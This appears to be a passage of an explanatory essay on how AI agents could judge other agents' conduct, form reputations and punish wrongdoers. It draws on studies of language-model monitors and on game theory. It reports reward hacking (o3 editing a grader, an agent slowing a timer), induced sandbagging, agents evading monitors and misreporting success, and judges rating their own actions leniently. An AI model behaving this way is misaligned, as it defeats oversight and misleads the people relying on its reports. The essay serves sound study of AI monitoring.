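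When a judge has little of either kind of evidence, it may consider an agent's associates. Boissier and colleagues imagine the Sheriff of Nottingham thinking worse of Friar Tuck after learning that he has joined Robin Hood's band, even though the Sheriff hasn't seen him do anything new. The inference is reasonable because most of the band are thieves, but it is wrong about Tuck.

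## How accurately current models judge other agents

Most tests of language models as judges give the judge detailed evidence. It reads a log of what an agent did during a task, often including the agent's written reasoning, and decides whether the agent misbehaved. The misbehaviour is usually reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing it. In one logged run, OpenAI's o3 model had to build a system for solving programming problems. It noticed that it shared a software library with the grading program and edited the grading function so that every answer would pass.

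### Auditors reading agents' logs

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, collected 10,919 agent logs for testing models that judge other agents and made 7,179 of them public. The full collection contains 103 logs in which an agent cheated unprompted and 1,014 that human reviewers confirmed as innocent. It also covers sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a task. METR found few natural examples of this, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag and had another model edit the instruction out of the recorded reasoning.

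A judge gives each log a suspicion score, and its operator sets the score above which it flags the log. METR estimated that its staff could handle flags on 5 per cent of innocent runs. At that false-positive rate, its best judges caught 87 per cent of the reward hacking and 78 per cent of the sandbagging.

A year later, Hall and Thompson's pilot study, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), reran the tests with two of METR's judges, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80 per cent of the sandbagging. GPT-5 caught 98 per cent of the reward hacking, according to OpenTools' summary of the study, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*. There are no figures for Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 because both refused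 to label the logs.

GPT-5 was also METR's best judge, so its score seems to have risen from 87 to 98 per cent on logs from the same collection. The full collection has only about a hundred cheating runs, so the eleven-point gap represents at most about eleven runs. A small difference in which runs each study used might explain it. It seems safer to treat 98 per cent as the top of a range.

Current models sometimes miss obvious misconduct. In one of METR's runs, an agent that had to speed up a program made the clock that timed it run a thousand times too slow, and left a comment calling this a "performance trick". The judge, o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not manipulated any timers.

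A fund's trading agent would have less evidence, since sellers do not share their logs. METR found that hiding an agent's reasoning from the judge made little difference to detecting reward hacking, which leaves traces in the code, but made sandbagging harder to detect. Spoofing is more like sandbagging, because the order looks ordinary and its purpose is what makes it wrong.

Results also vary a great deal between judges. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly cheap models on 5,021 cases from six datasets. With the same cut-off for every model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2 per cent of the innocent cases and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3 per cent. The four strongest models with complete results did worse on long logs of agents using tools, the kind of record an agent trading all day produces. Their accuracy was 11 to 16 percentage points lower than on the other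 material, and they caught 25 to 28 points less of the cheating.

Some misconduct can be detected only by comparing several logs. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that judges reading one log at a time miss these failures.

Training a judge on examples helps mainly with the kind of misconduct in the examples. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to recognise insecure code. The share it missed fell from 59 per cent to zero, but after training it still missed 86 per cent of the cases in which an agent had exploited a loophole in a programming task. Rewarding a judge for finding trouble can also teach it to fabricate alarming findings, as Rosu and Wang (2026) found in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. They kept false alarms very low by changing the reward to a comparison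 between two investigations and making half the training targets innocent.

### Cheating, honest failure and the wording of the question

An agent may wrongly report success because it cheated or because it made a mistake, and a judge that cannot tell these apart will accuse many honest but incompetent agents of cheating. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tests this with a task in which an agent has to match orders with delivery records. The agent's visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can cheat by deleting difficult orders from the list or by marking orders complete without checking them. Kezendirane replayed each run to establish what had happened.

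The judges saw 14 runs with attempted cheating and 35 honest failures. One prompt named the two forbidden actions as the only ones that counted as manipulation. The other defined manipulation as any action that raises the visible score without real progress.

| Judge | Prompt | Cheating caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two named actions | 13 | 20 |
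| Llama 3.1 8B | Defined by effect | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two named actions | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Defined by effect | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules, no model | – | 14 | 1 |

The small judge flagged most of the honest failures as cheating under one wording of the question. Under another, it flagged none of them but missed most of the actual cheating. The more capable judge's verdicts changed much less with the wording, although 14 cheating runs are too few to estimate its accuracy precisely.

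Kezendirane then tested a trick that no prompt mentioned, in which the agent padded its list with easy extra orders. Gemini usually described the padding correctly but did not call it manipulation in any of the first 5 runs or in any of 25 more. The small judge, given the full log, flagged all 25 and none of 25 similar but honest cases, but its explanations described events that had not happened. An owner would struggle to defend an accusation with such an explanation, even if the accused agent was guilty.

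Other changes of wording have mixed effects. Yang and colleagues tested 22 models on 3,010 cases, half of them innocent, and found that models that missed less misconduct tended to flag more innocent behaviour (a correlation of −0.54). On explicit safety violations, asking a judge to quote its evidence led it to miss fewer cases but raise many more false alarms. Quan and colleagues found that removing the thinking passages from the log improved one judge and worsened another. An owner therefore has to test the exact combination of model, prompt and log format that the agent will use.

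### Leniency towards oneself and one's relatives

Models judge their own actions more leniently in some circumstances. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated the same actions both in a fresh conversation and in one where the model appeared to have just taken the action before a user asked for a rating. Models often rated the action as safer or more correct in the second case. In one setting, they became five times more likely to approve code in which they had obeyed a malicious hidden instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaks of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared to be its own.

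Merely telling a model that it had written the code typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias seems to come from having the action in the model's own turns of the conversation. When a fund's agent judges a seller built on the same model, the seller's conduct would normally appear outside the agent's own turns, so this bias should be weak. It could be stronger if the two agents had planned the trade together.

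Evidence is mixed on whether models favour related models. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work in which models preferred text from similar systems. But in a control test in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a Qwen judge and a DeepSeek judge had nearly the same scores (0.605 and 0.615) on accounts written by a smaller Qwen model. When METR told its judges which model they were reading, their detection of sandbagging did not change.

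How models *treat* each other does depend on family. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured whether five models would comfort, help or share computing time with another agent. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more considerate to their own families, and Grok 4.3 was less considerate to its own. Averaged over all settings, the gaps reached 13 percentage points. Nobody has yet established that being more considerate to their own family leads current models to judge its conduct more leniently.

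Agents may judge each other more accurately when they have better information about individuals. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) ran about 4,400 small societies of agents with arbitrary group labels. Agents favoured their own group mainly because they had seen other members do so, and an individual's reputation overrode the label. An easy precaution would be to remove the underlying model's name from a case and give the judge the agent's record instead.

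Judges can also side with an unfamiliar agent after reading its reasoning. METR used AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts after a swarm of agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hall and Thompson report METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models it used, often accepted an agent's own point of view without question. A judge that does this is making a fully informed judgement when nobody asked for one, and would excuse Prince John because it would accept his point of view too.

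### Clear violations and contested cases

Nearly all these accuracy figures concern acts that people can label with some confidence, such as editing a grader, but even then people can disagree about how to classify them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a benchmark, the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, that since August 2026 has given a score of zero to attempts flagged as reward hacking. Its criteria for reward hacking include finding a reference solution by searching the web. One could call that cheating, or blame whoever left the answer online. A judge can accurately report that the agent looked up the solution without settling that dispute.

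Two judges may also agree because they share a standard. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a study of how reward hacking develops, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 94 per cent of yes-or-no labels, and their averaged label matched human labels on 92 per cent of the examples checked. These results are encouraging for questions of this type, but raw agreement can make judges look more reliable than they are when one answer is rare. Two judges that each said "no" at random 95 per cent of the time would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 per cent of cases.

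There is much less evidence on how accurately models judge contested moral cases. Khullar and colleagues included ethical dilemmas, some from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, but they measured whether ratings shifted when a model took an answer to be its own, not whether the ratings were right.

The closest evidence on moral differences between models concerns their own conduct. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in business dilemmas, such as whether to report earnings truthfully to a partner or to train a product on data that violates users' privacy. The share of moral choices ranged from 7.9 per cent for Qwen-3-235B to 76.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Newer models may differ less, and a model that cheats its partner might still condemn another for doing so. But differences this large make it rash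 to assume that judges built on different models will reach the same moral verdict.

The 98 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how accurately an agent would answer questions such as whether a fund did wrong by selling quickly to repay its clients. An owner could instead judge a few hundred realistic cases personally and measure how often the agent agrees. This would show how faithfully the agent applies the owner's standards, which is what the owner needs to know when choosing partners, but someone accused under those standards could still reasonably reject them.

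### What a flag is worth

Suppose a judge catches 98 per cent of misconduct and flags 5 per cent of innocent acts. It examines 10,000 acts, of which 1 per cent are misconduct:

guilty acts flagged: 100 × 0.98 = 98

innocent acts flagged: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

Only 98 of the 593 flags are correct, or about one in six. The judge is accurate, but innocent acts are so common that the small share it wrongly flags outnumbers the guilty acts.

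The rate of misconduct matters as much as the quality of the judge. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of agents evading monitors in about 2 per cent of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success at a similar rate. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an open agent model, confirmed four reward hacks in 4,352 runs, or about 0.1 per cent, though it counted only cases with a proven link to manipulation.

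| Share of acts that are misconduct | Guilty acts flagged | Innocent acts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 196 | 490 | 29% |
| 1% | 98 | 495 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 500 | 2% |

OpenTools reports a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches for the auditors in Hall and Thompson's study. The judge in this example would produce that ratio if about 3.3 per cent of acts were misconduct. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat. Less cheating means that a larger share of any judge's flags will fall on innocent agents unless the judges improve too.

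A single flag should barely change the fund's opinion of a seller, but a tally of flags can be informative. Over 200 acts, an innocent seller would collect about 10 flags and one that spoofs a tenth of the time about 29. This works only if the errors are scattered, and a market maker that cancels orders for good reasons might trigger the same false alarm every day. Hall and Thompson similarly consider their auditors extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but unsuitable where somebody has to catch nearly every case. The estimate also requires an accurate false-alarm rate. If the judge flagged 6 per cent of innocent acts and its owner assumed 5, the owner would estimate misconduct at about 2 per cent when it was really 1 per cent.

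If the fund's agent refused every flagged offer, it would lose about five good trades for each bad one it avoided. That is worth it if a bad trade costs more than five times what a good one earns, which may well be true of fraud but probably not of minor rudeness in a negotiation. An innocent seller would lose one trade in twenty and could usually sell to somebody else.

At ten minutes a case, a compliance officer would need about 99 hours to check the 593 flagged acts, compared with 1,667 hours for all 10,000. The flags are useful as leads for a person who knows that most of them are wrong. Anthropic reports that a person working with an automated auditor identified three overt saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless agents, which is promising but covers only five cases. Sending the same 593 flags to other traders as accusations would damage the reputations of hundreds of innocent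 traders, even if no agent had lied.

If fines were automatic, five out of six would punish innocent acts. For nine in ten fines to be deserved, the judge could flag only about 11 of the 9,900 innocent acts, a false-alarm rate of 0.11 per cent, and a cut-off that strict would normally miss more guilty acts. Adding a second judge with the same error rates and independent mistakes would reduce the number of innocent acts flagged from 495 to about 25, while still confirming 96 of the guilty ones. But two models may well make the same mistake, so the second check should use different evidence, such as a replay of the run or the seller's own explanation.

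## Turning judgements into trust and choice of partners

A single flag is little evidence about a seller, so an agent needs a way to combine its verdicts. In the model by Boissier and colleagues, the agent combines them into an ethical image, a running summary of how far another agent's past actions conform to a given ethics. It consults this image when deciding whether to trust that agent.

### From verdicts to an ethical image

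The judge sorts the actions it has observed into those that conform to the ethics and those that don't. It gives each action a weight, which may depend on how long ago the action happened or how serious its consequences were. The image is the conforming actions' share of the total weight:

image = weight of conforming actions / weight of all observed actions

The judge converts this number, between 0 and 1, into one of three grades: improper, neutral or congruent. If the grade reaches the owner's trust threshold, the judge adds a belief that it trusts the other agent. The boundaries between the grades are a matter of choice. In an example from Boissier and colleagues, "congruent" starts at 0.75, but in their program it starts at 0.6 and "improper" covers everything below 0.4.

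Suppose a fund's agent has watched a seller do five things, and the first two were wrong.

| | Act 1 (wrong) | Act 2 (wrong) | Act 3 | Act 4 | Act 5 | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Rising weights | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12/15 = 0.8 |

With a threshold of 0.75, the fund's agent rejects the seller under equal weights and accepts it under rising ones. Rising weights represent forgiveness, which Boissier and colleagues treat as a value that favours high weights on recent observations. They also penalise recent lapses more heavily. If the seller's last two acts had been wrong instead of its first two, its image under rising weights would be 6/15, or 0.4.

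A judge can be tolerant of agents with a short record by keeping its moral threshold, the lowest grade at which a single action counts as conforming, low until it has seen enough of their conduct. Suppose one of a newcomer's first three acts was moral and two were neutral. The newcomer's image is 1/3 if the judge counts only moral acts, and 1 if it also accepts neutral ones. Boissier and colleagues give, as an example of an ethics of trust, the rule that it is immoral to build trust without tolerance and forgiveness.

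False alarms are another reason to be patient with newcomers. A judge with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate has a 14 per cent chance of wrongly flagging at least one of an honest newcomer's first three acts. One flag in three acts lowers the newcomer's image to 0.67, below the threshold.

Dishonest sellers can exploit both kinds of leniency. If the judge is forgiving, a seller can cheat and then behave well until the old acts hardly count. If the judge is tolerant, a seller that can return under a new name never has to leave the grace period. If all sales count equally, a seller that is honest in nine sales worth £1,000 each and cheats in a tenth worth £50,000 still has an image of 0.9. Weighting the sales by value lowers it to 9/59, or about 0.15.

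The threshold must also suit the judge's accuracy. Suppose again that the judge catches 98 per cent of misconduct and flags 5 per cent of innocent acts, and that it weights all acts equally. If a seller spoofs in a fifth of its acts, the judge will flag 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 23.6 per cent of them. The seller's image will settle at about 0.76, so it would pass a threshold of 0.75. An honest seller's image would settle at 0.95, and after a couple of hundred observations a threshold near 0.9 would separate the two well.

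An agent has only one ethical image of another agent, but it can keep several moral images, each covering a different set of moral rules. When the fund's agent needs a broker, it might consult a seller's record on honesty and ignore the one on the environment. Moral rules can also refer to these images. Boissier and colleagues give the example of a rule that it is immoral to be dishonest towards an agent one trusts to be honest. An agent with no other rule about honesty would be free to deceive any agent it judged dishonest, including those it had misjudged.

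An agent's record in one kind of dealing may be a poor guide to its conduct in another. Backmann and colleagues paired language models with different opponents in a public goods game and in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The conduct of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet varied little in the public goods game and more in the prisoner's dilemma, while DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern. A record from group projects might therefore mislead a fund that wants a partner for a private deal.

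### Ethical images in a simulated market

Boissier and colleagues tried the model in their simulated asset market, which again mixed ethical speculators with traders that each placed random orders in one asset or in all of them. The ethical agents bought when the average price over the last 20 minutes was above the average over the last 40, and sold when it was below. They did the reverse when the price left its usual range. The ethical agents were split into three groups, each with a different theory of the good.

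Whenever a buyer and a seller completed a trade, the agents received a message and updated their images of both parties, weighting all actions equally. Boissier and colleagues plotted the images that one ethical agent formed of the others. The images of agents that shared the judge's ethics stayed close to one another. Most of the other images moved slowly towards values that depended on the agents' behaviour.

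Some of the random traders stayed at exactly 0 or 1 because they had to trade in assets that the judge's ethics either always condemned or always approved, so nothing they did could change their image. A trader is not the most unethical agent in the market just because its programmer assigned it to place random orders in a nuclear company's shares. Boissier and colleagues say that their model evaluates only whether behaviour conforms to an ethics, not the intentions behind it.

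An agent can therefore build images from trades alone. But the simulation is weak evidence that images help agents choose partners, because the published results report how the images changed and not whether agents that relied on them did better. The judge also had an unusually easy task, because it received an accurate message about every completed trade and who had made it.

### Reputation among strangers

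An agent that has never seen the seller before cannot use an ethical image of it, but can rely on what others have seen. Biologists who study the evolution of cooperation call the resulting pattern indirect reciprocity, in which one individual helps another because the other has helped third parties.

*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) models indirect reciprocity with random pairs of players. One player in each pair, the donor, can give up an amount *c* of payoff so that the other gains a larger amount *b*. Helping raises the donor's score by one point, and refusing lowers it by one. Each player helps anyone whose score is at least *k*, a threshold that can differ between players. In one simulation, 100 players started with random values of *k*, and those with higher payoffs had more offspring. After 166 generations,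 every player had *k* = 0, so they all helped anyone whose score was not negative.

Such a system works only if enough players know one another's records. Suppose that everybody helps except when they know that the recipient refused to help last time. A player that refuses saves *c* now. When it next needs help, the donor knows about the refusal with probability *q*, and in that case the player loses *b*. Refusing is a bad bargain if the expected loss *qb* is larger than *c*, that is, if

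*q* > *c*/*b*.

Nowak and Sigmund prove that cooperation can be stable only if players interact often enough and the chance that a potential donor knows a player's record is greater than the ratio of what the donor gives up to what the recipient gains. If the recipient gains five times what the donor gives up, more than one potential donor in five has to know the player's record.

That becomes harder as a group grows. When about ten onlookers saw each interaction, cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of the population in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100. A few dozen trading agents might keep each other honest by watching, but a market of thousands would need some way to pass on records.

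Even a successful system of scores tended to decay. Where nearly everybody helps, players that help without checking scores do just as well as those that check, and their numbers can grow by chance. Defectors then exploit them and multiply until players that check scores take over again. This cycle never ended in Nowak and Sigmund's long simulations. Similarly, an owner might be tempted to switch off an agent's judgement after a year with little trouble, when a cheat would gain most from its absence.

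Image scoring has another defect, which Nowak and Sigmund acknowledge. A player that refuses to help a known defector loses a point. In a market with such scores, a fund that turned a spoofer away would look uncooperative to anyone who saw only the refusal.

### Did the other agent deserve it?

The remedy is to consider the recipient's reputation when judging the donor. Under a norm called simple standing, the only wrong is refusing to help somebody with a good reputation. Under stern judging, it is also wrong to help somebody with a bad one.

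| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | good | good | good |
| Refused a good recipient | bad | bad | bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | good | good | bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | bad | good | good |

In 2004, Ohtsuki and Iwasa systematically searched norms of this kind, also allowing the verdict to depend on the donor's earlier reputation. If every reputation is either good or bad, a strategy consists of a verdict on each of eight kinds of act and an action for each of four kinds of situation, which gives 2<sup>8</sup> × 2<sup>4</sup> = 4,096 strategies (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018, *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*). Ohtsuki and Iwasa found eight that keep cooperation stable, now known as the leading eight. Under all eight, helping a good recipient gives the donor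 a good reputation and refusing to help one gives the donor a bad reputation. They differ in how bad recipients should be treated.

Stern judging would suit a fund that thinks it wrong to do business with a known spoofer, because it also puts pressure on everyone who deals with the spoofer. But it makes each verdict depend on an earlier verdict about another agent, so a mistake about one agent can lead to mistakes about others.

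### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa avoided that problem by assuming that everybody always agrees about everybody's reputation. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* points out that this amounts to having a central authority assign the reputations. Agents that judge for themselves will sometimes see different things or misread what they see.

Suppose that a fund's agent, a broker's agent and a seller's agent all use stern judging in a market where everybody has a good reputation. The fund's agent misreads one of the seller's acts, privately marks the seller as bad, and then refuses to help it. This is right by the fund's own records, but everybody else sees it refuse a good agent and marks it as bad. Next, the broker's agent refuses to help the fund's agent. The other traders approve, but the fund's agent still considers itself good, so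 it marks the broker as bad. After one misreading and two refusals, the fund's agent disagrees with the rest of the market about the seller, the broker and itself, although everybody has applied the same norm correctly to what they believed.

Hilbe and colleagues simulated such disagreements for each of the leading eight norms. Every player kept its own list of who was good, saw 90 per cent of the interactions it was not part of, and misread 5 per cent of what it saw. A third of the players followed the norm, a third always helped and a third never did. Under stern judging, the players that followed the norm eventually assigned reputations that were no better than random. Under four of the norms, including stern judging, they thought well of 31 to 50 per cent of the players that never helped. Under these four norms, a bad player earns approval by refusing to help another bad player, so the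 players that never helped earned good reputations by refusing each other.

Hilbe and colleagues then let players copy more successful players. Five of the eight norms sustained no cooperation. The most successful was consistent standing, which resembles stern judging but expects two players with bad reputations to help each other. Its followers dominated the population 89 per cent of the time in the standard runs. Even so, cooperation under the three norms that sustained it typically stayed below 70 per cent.

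These results are discouraging for a market of independent judges, because even METR's best language-model judges, at the setting it used, erred at least as often as these simulated players. But the players made their mistakes independently, whereas agents built on the same model would probably share many of theirs, so their opinions would stay aligned. Cooperation might then survive better, but any seller they all misjudged would lose out.

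Hilbe and colleagues' players could not talk to one another. The paper suggests that norms which fail under private information may support full cooperation when observers share and discuss what they know. A platform could share observers' information by publishing one record for each agent, provided it can tell which contributors to believe. Later modelling also suggests that a finer scale than "good" and "bad" makes cooperation more robust. Boissier and colleagues' images already have such a scale, but an agent would lose much of the scale's benefit if it reported only whether it trusts a seller.

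### Learning to choose partners

These models pair agents at random, but a fund can usually choose its broker. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied what agents learn when they can choose their partners. Each agent picked a partner for a round of the prisoner's dilemma after seeing only what every other agent had done in its last game. Two cooperators got 3 points each, and two defectors got 1 each. If one defected and the other cooperated, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0. The agents had no moral rules and learned by trial and error to increase their own points.

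Agents paired at random learned to defect and never stopped. Agents that could choose their partners also began by defecting. By about the 2,500th episode of training, they had become better at finding agents that had cooperated, and they exploited them. From about the 5,000th episode, more agents learned to defect against partners that had defected last time. After about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation, and most agents were copying their partner's previous move, a strategy known as tit-for-tat.

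The exploitative phase matters for any public record of good conduct because cheats can also use the record to choose partners. A list of sellers that always honour their agreements also shows cheats which sellers are unlikely to retaliate. Choosing partners made cooperation possible here only because agents also learned to treat defectors differently. Agents that retaliated against defectors were then chosen less often, because their own last move counted as a defection. Image scoring has the same defect. At one stage the highest earners were agents that always cooperated, which benefited because the tit-for-tat agents disciplined defectors.

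Anastassacos and colleagues did not let an agent refuse to play once another had picked it, so its only defence was to defect. This may also have made agents easier to exploit. A fund's agent, however, can decline a trade.

*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) added moral differences to this kind of experiment. Its agents also chose partners for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but many of them received an internal reward for acting morally as well as points from the game. The moral reward varied between agents. One might lose reward for defecting against a partner that had cooperated, while another might gain reward based on the pair's total points. Some kinds of moral agent steered selfish agents towards cooperation. Partner choice can therefore affect the conduct of agents that have no moral reward, as long as they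 can still learn. A seller whose program is fixed would not respond, though its owner might.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, offer slight evidence against a general rule that agents should choose partners who share their ethics. They gave each agent a preferred division of rewards between itself and others, expressed as an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic), and grouped agents at random. In one game, apples grew only if an agent left the orchard to clean a polluted river. Mixed populations with an average angle of 75° earned about 1,939 points, compared with 564 for populations of identical altruists.

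In a second game, about harvesting apples without exhausting the supply, the identical altruists outscored the mixed populations by 1,553 points to 1,168. The mixed populations were also less altruistic on average, and McKee and colleagues had no population of identical agents at 75° to compare them with. The first result may therefore be due as much to their lower average altruism as to their diversity.

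### What judging costs

A cautious agent loses time assessing a possible partner and may turn away a good one. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Why Are We Moral?*, using language-model agents in a simulated hunter-gatherer society. The agents could gather plants, hunt, share food, send messages, rob, fight and have children. Hunting was safer in a group, so they had reason to invite others.

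Each run began with eight agents, two of each moral type, and children inherited their parents' type. The prompts told universal agents to care about everyone, reciprocal agents to care about those who did the same, kin-focused agents to care about their family, and selfish agents to care only about themselves. Unlike universal agents, reciprocal agents therefore had to judge others before helping them. Zhou and colleagues counted the runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps.

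| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the standard setting, kin-focused agents did best by accepting the universal agents' help and using what they saved for their own children. Judgement seemed to help when food was scarce, because reciprocal agents shared within their coalition and kept free-riders out. When Zhou and colleagues hid the agents' types, universal agents survived in every run. Reciprocal agents had to infer types from behaviour, and sometimes mistook a cooperative agent for a selfish one and shut it out. Kin-focused agents passed as generally helpful until others noticed whom they helped.

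Zhou and colleagues call this the cost of moral judgement. They argue that agents that cooperate unconditionally do best when others are hard to judge, because nobody can misread them and their reputation settles quickly. The case studies make this mechanism plausible, but the survival counts give it little support. A type with an even chance of surviving each run would survive four out of four one time in sixteen. Reciprocal agents should have suffered most when types were hidden, yet they survived in half of those runs and only a quarter of the standard ones. Zhou and colleagues also say that universal agents led in the setting with less time to talk, but reciprocal agents survived in more of its runs.

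The hidden types were also fairly easy to recognise. Given a record of the agents' behaviour, GPT-5 identified their types with about 89 per cent accuracy. Starace and Soule's classifiers did far worse, though they had to choose from nine moral outlooks instead of four. The selfish agents quickly exposed themselves by robbing and attacking others, and they died out in every run with hidden types. Unconditional cooperation is much riskier when the worst agents look ordinary, as a spoofer does.

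A fund can reduce its losses from early misjudgements by starting with small trades. Its agent could accept these from almost any unfamiliar seller, build an image of the seller from the results, and raise the seller's credit limit as evidence accumulates. If the agent weights each act by the amount at stake, a seller cannot earn a large limit through many small honest sales.

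## Punishing other agents

A fund's agent can refuse to trade with a spoofer, but it still has to buy and sell at prices that the spoofer distorts. In the public goods game, a free-rider that nobody can expel keeps taking its share of the pot. Agents that cannot avoid a wrongdoer may be able to make its conduct unprofitable.

### The punisher pays and everyone benefits

In the four-player public goods game, a free-rider gains 12 tokens by contributing nothing, so a fine must exceed 12 tokens to deter it. Suppose one player free-rides on three full contributors, and players can fine each other after seeing the contributions, paying one token for every three the target loses. A fine of 15 tokens then costs five, and is enough to deter the free-rider if it expects the same fine next time.

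Once the free-rider contributes, each of the other three players ends with 32 tokens instead of 24. A player that spent 5 tokens to impose the fine alone recovers them within a round. But the two players that paid nothing also gain 8 tokens, so each of the three would rather leave the fine to somebody else. Economists call this second-order free-riding. If all three wait for another to act, nobody fines the free-rider.

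The problem gets worse as groups grow. In a group of 40 with the same multiplier of 1.6, a player gains 19.2 tokens by free-riding, so a fine large enough to deter it costs the punisher seven tokens. One more contributor brings each of the other members 0.8 tokens a round, so a member that paid for the whole fine itself would need nine rounds to get its money back.

Successful punishment also weakens the punishers' position. When everybody contributes, nobody has to pay to fine anyone, so players that would never punish earn exactly as much as those that would. The non-punishers can then multiply unnoticed, just as players that helped without checking scores did in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations.

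### What people do

People punish more than this reasoning predicts. Fehr and Gächter reported in *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002) that participants paid to fine even free-riders they would not meet again, and that participants contributed more when they could impose fines.

People with the power to punish do not always use it on the right people. *Antisocial punishment across societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) found that participants in some cities also fined people who had contributed more than they had. Where this was common, the power to fine did little to increase cooperation. Some of these fines may have been revenge on suspected punishers. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) discusses another motive, that agents competing for partners can gain by damaging a rival. This motive could easily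 arise between trading agents whose owners compete for the same clients.

### Punishing those who fail to punish

In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a remedy for second-order free-riding, which he called a metanorm: players punish anyone who sees a violation and lets it pass. His simulated players differed in boldness (how readily they cheated) and vengefulness (how readily they punished cheaters). Without the metanorm, punishing a cheater only lowered the punisher's own score, and the norm against cheating tended to collapse. The norm could hold when players who ignored cheating also risked punishment.

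The difficulty is that somebody then has to punish those who fail to enforce the metanorm, and so on without end. Dasgupta and Musolesi describe a way to avoid this, in which members pay into a common fund for fines before the game starts. Anyone who has not paid is then easy to identify, even if nobody has cheated yet. But somebody has to run the fund, so this is already a step from punishment by peers towards punishment by an institution.

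A metanorm can also protect a bad norm. Anagnou and Salge cite a result by Boyd and Richerson that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, whatever its other consequences. Horiguchi and colleagues (2024) found an example when they rebuilt Axelrod's simulation with language-model agents. The agents could evolve metanorms. But when the prompts made them very bold and very vengeful, nearly all of them cheated in two of the ten runs, and they punished the agents that had punished cheats. Horiguchi and colleagues think the agents saw punishing cheats as disrupting order.

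### Language models that can impose fines

In an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), people chose each round whether to join a group whose members could fine and reward one another or a group without sanctions. Many preferred the group without sanctions at first, but by the final rounds about 93 per cent chose the group with them. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with language models in *Corrupted by Reasoning*.

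Seven agents played 15 rounds, again with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to take three from another member or to give it one. The agents could not talk to each other, and the experimenters changed their labels every round, so no agent could keep retaliating against another across rounds.

| | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Fines per reward | Average payoff per round |
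|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini (high) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

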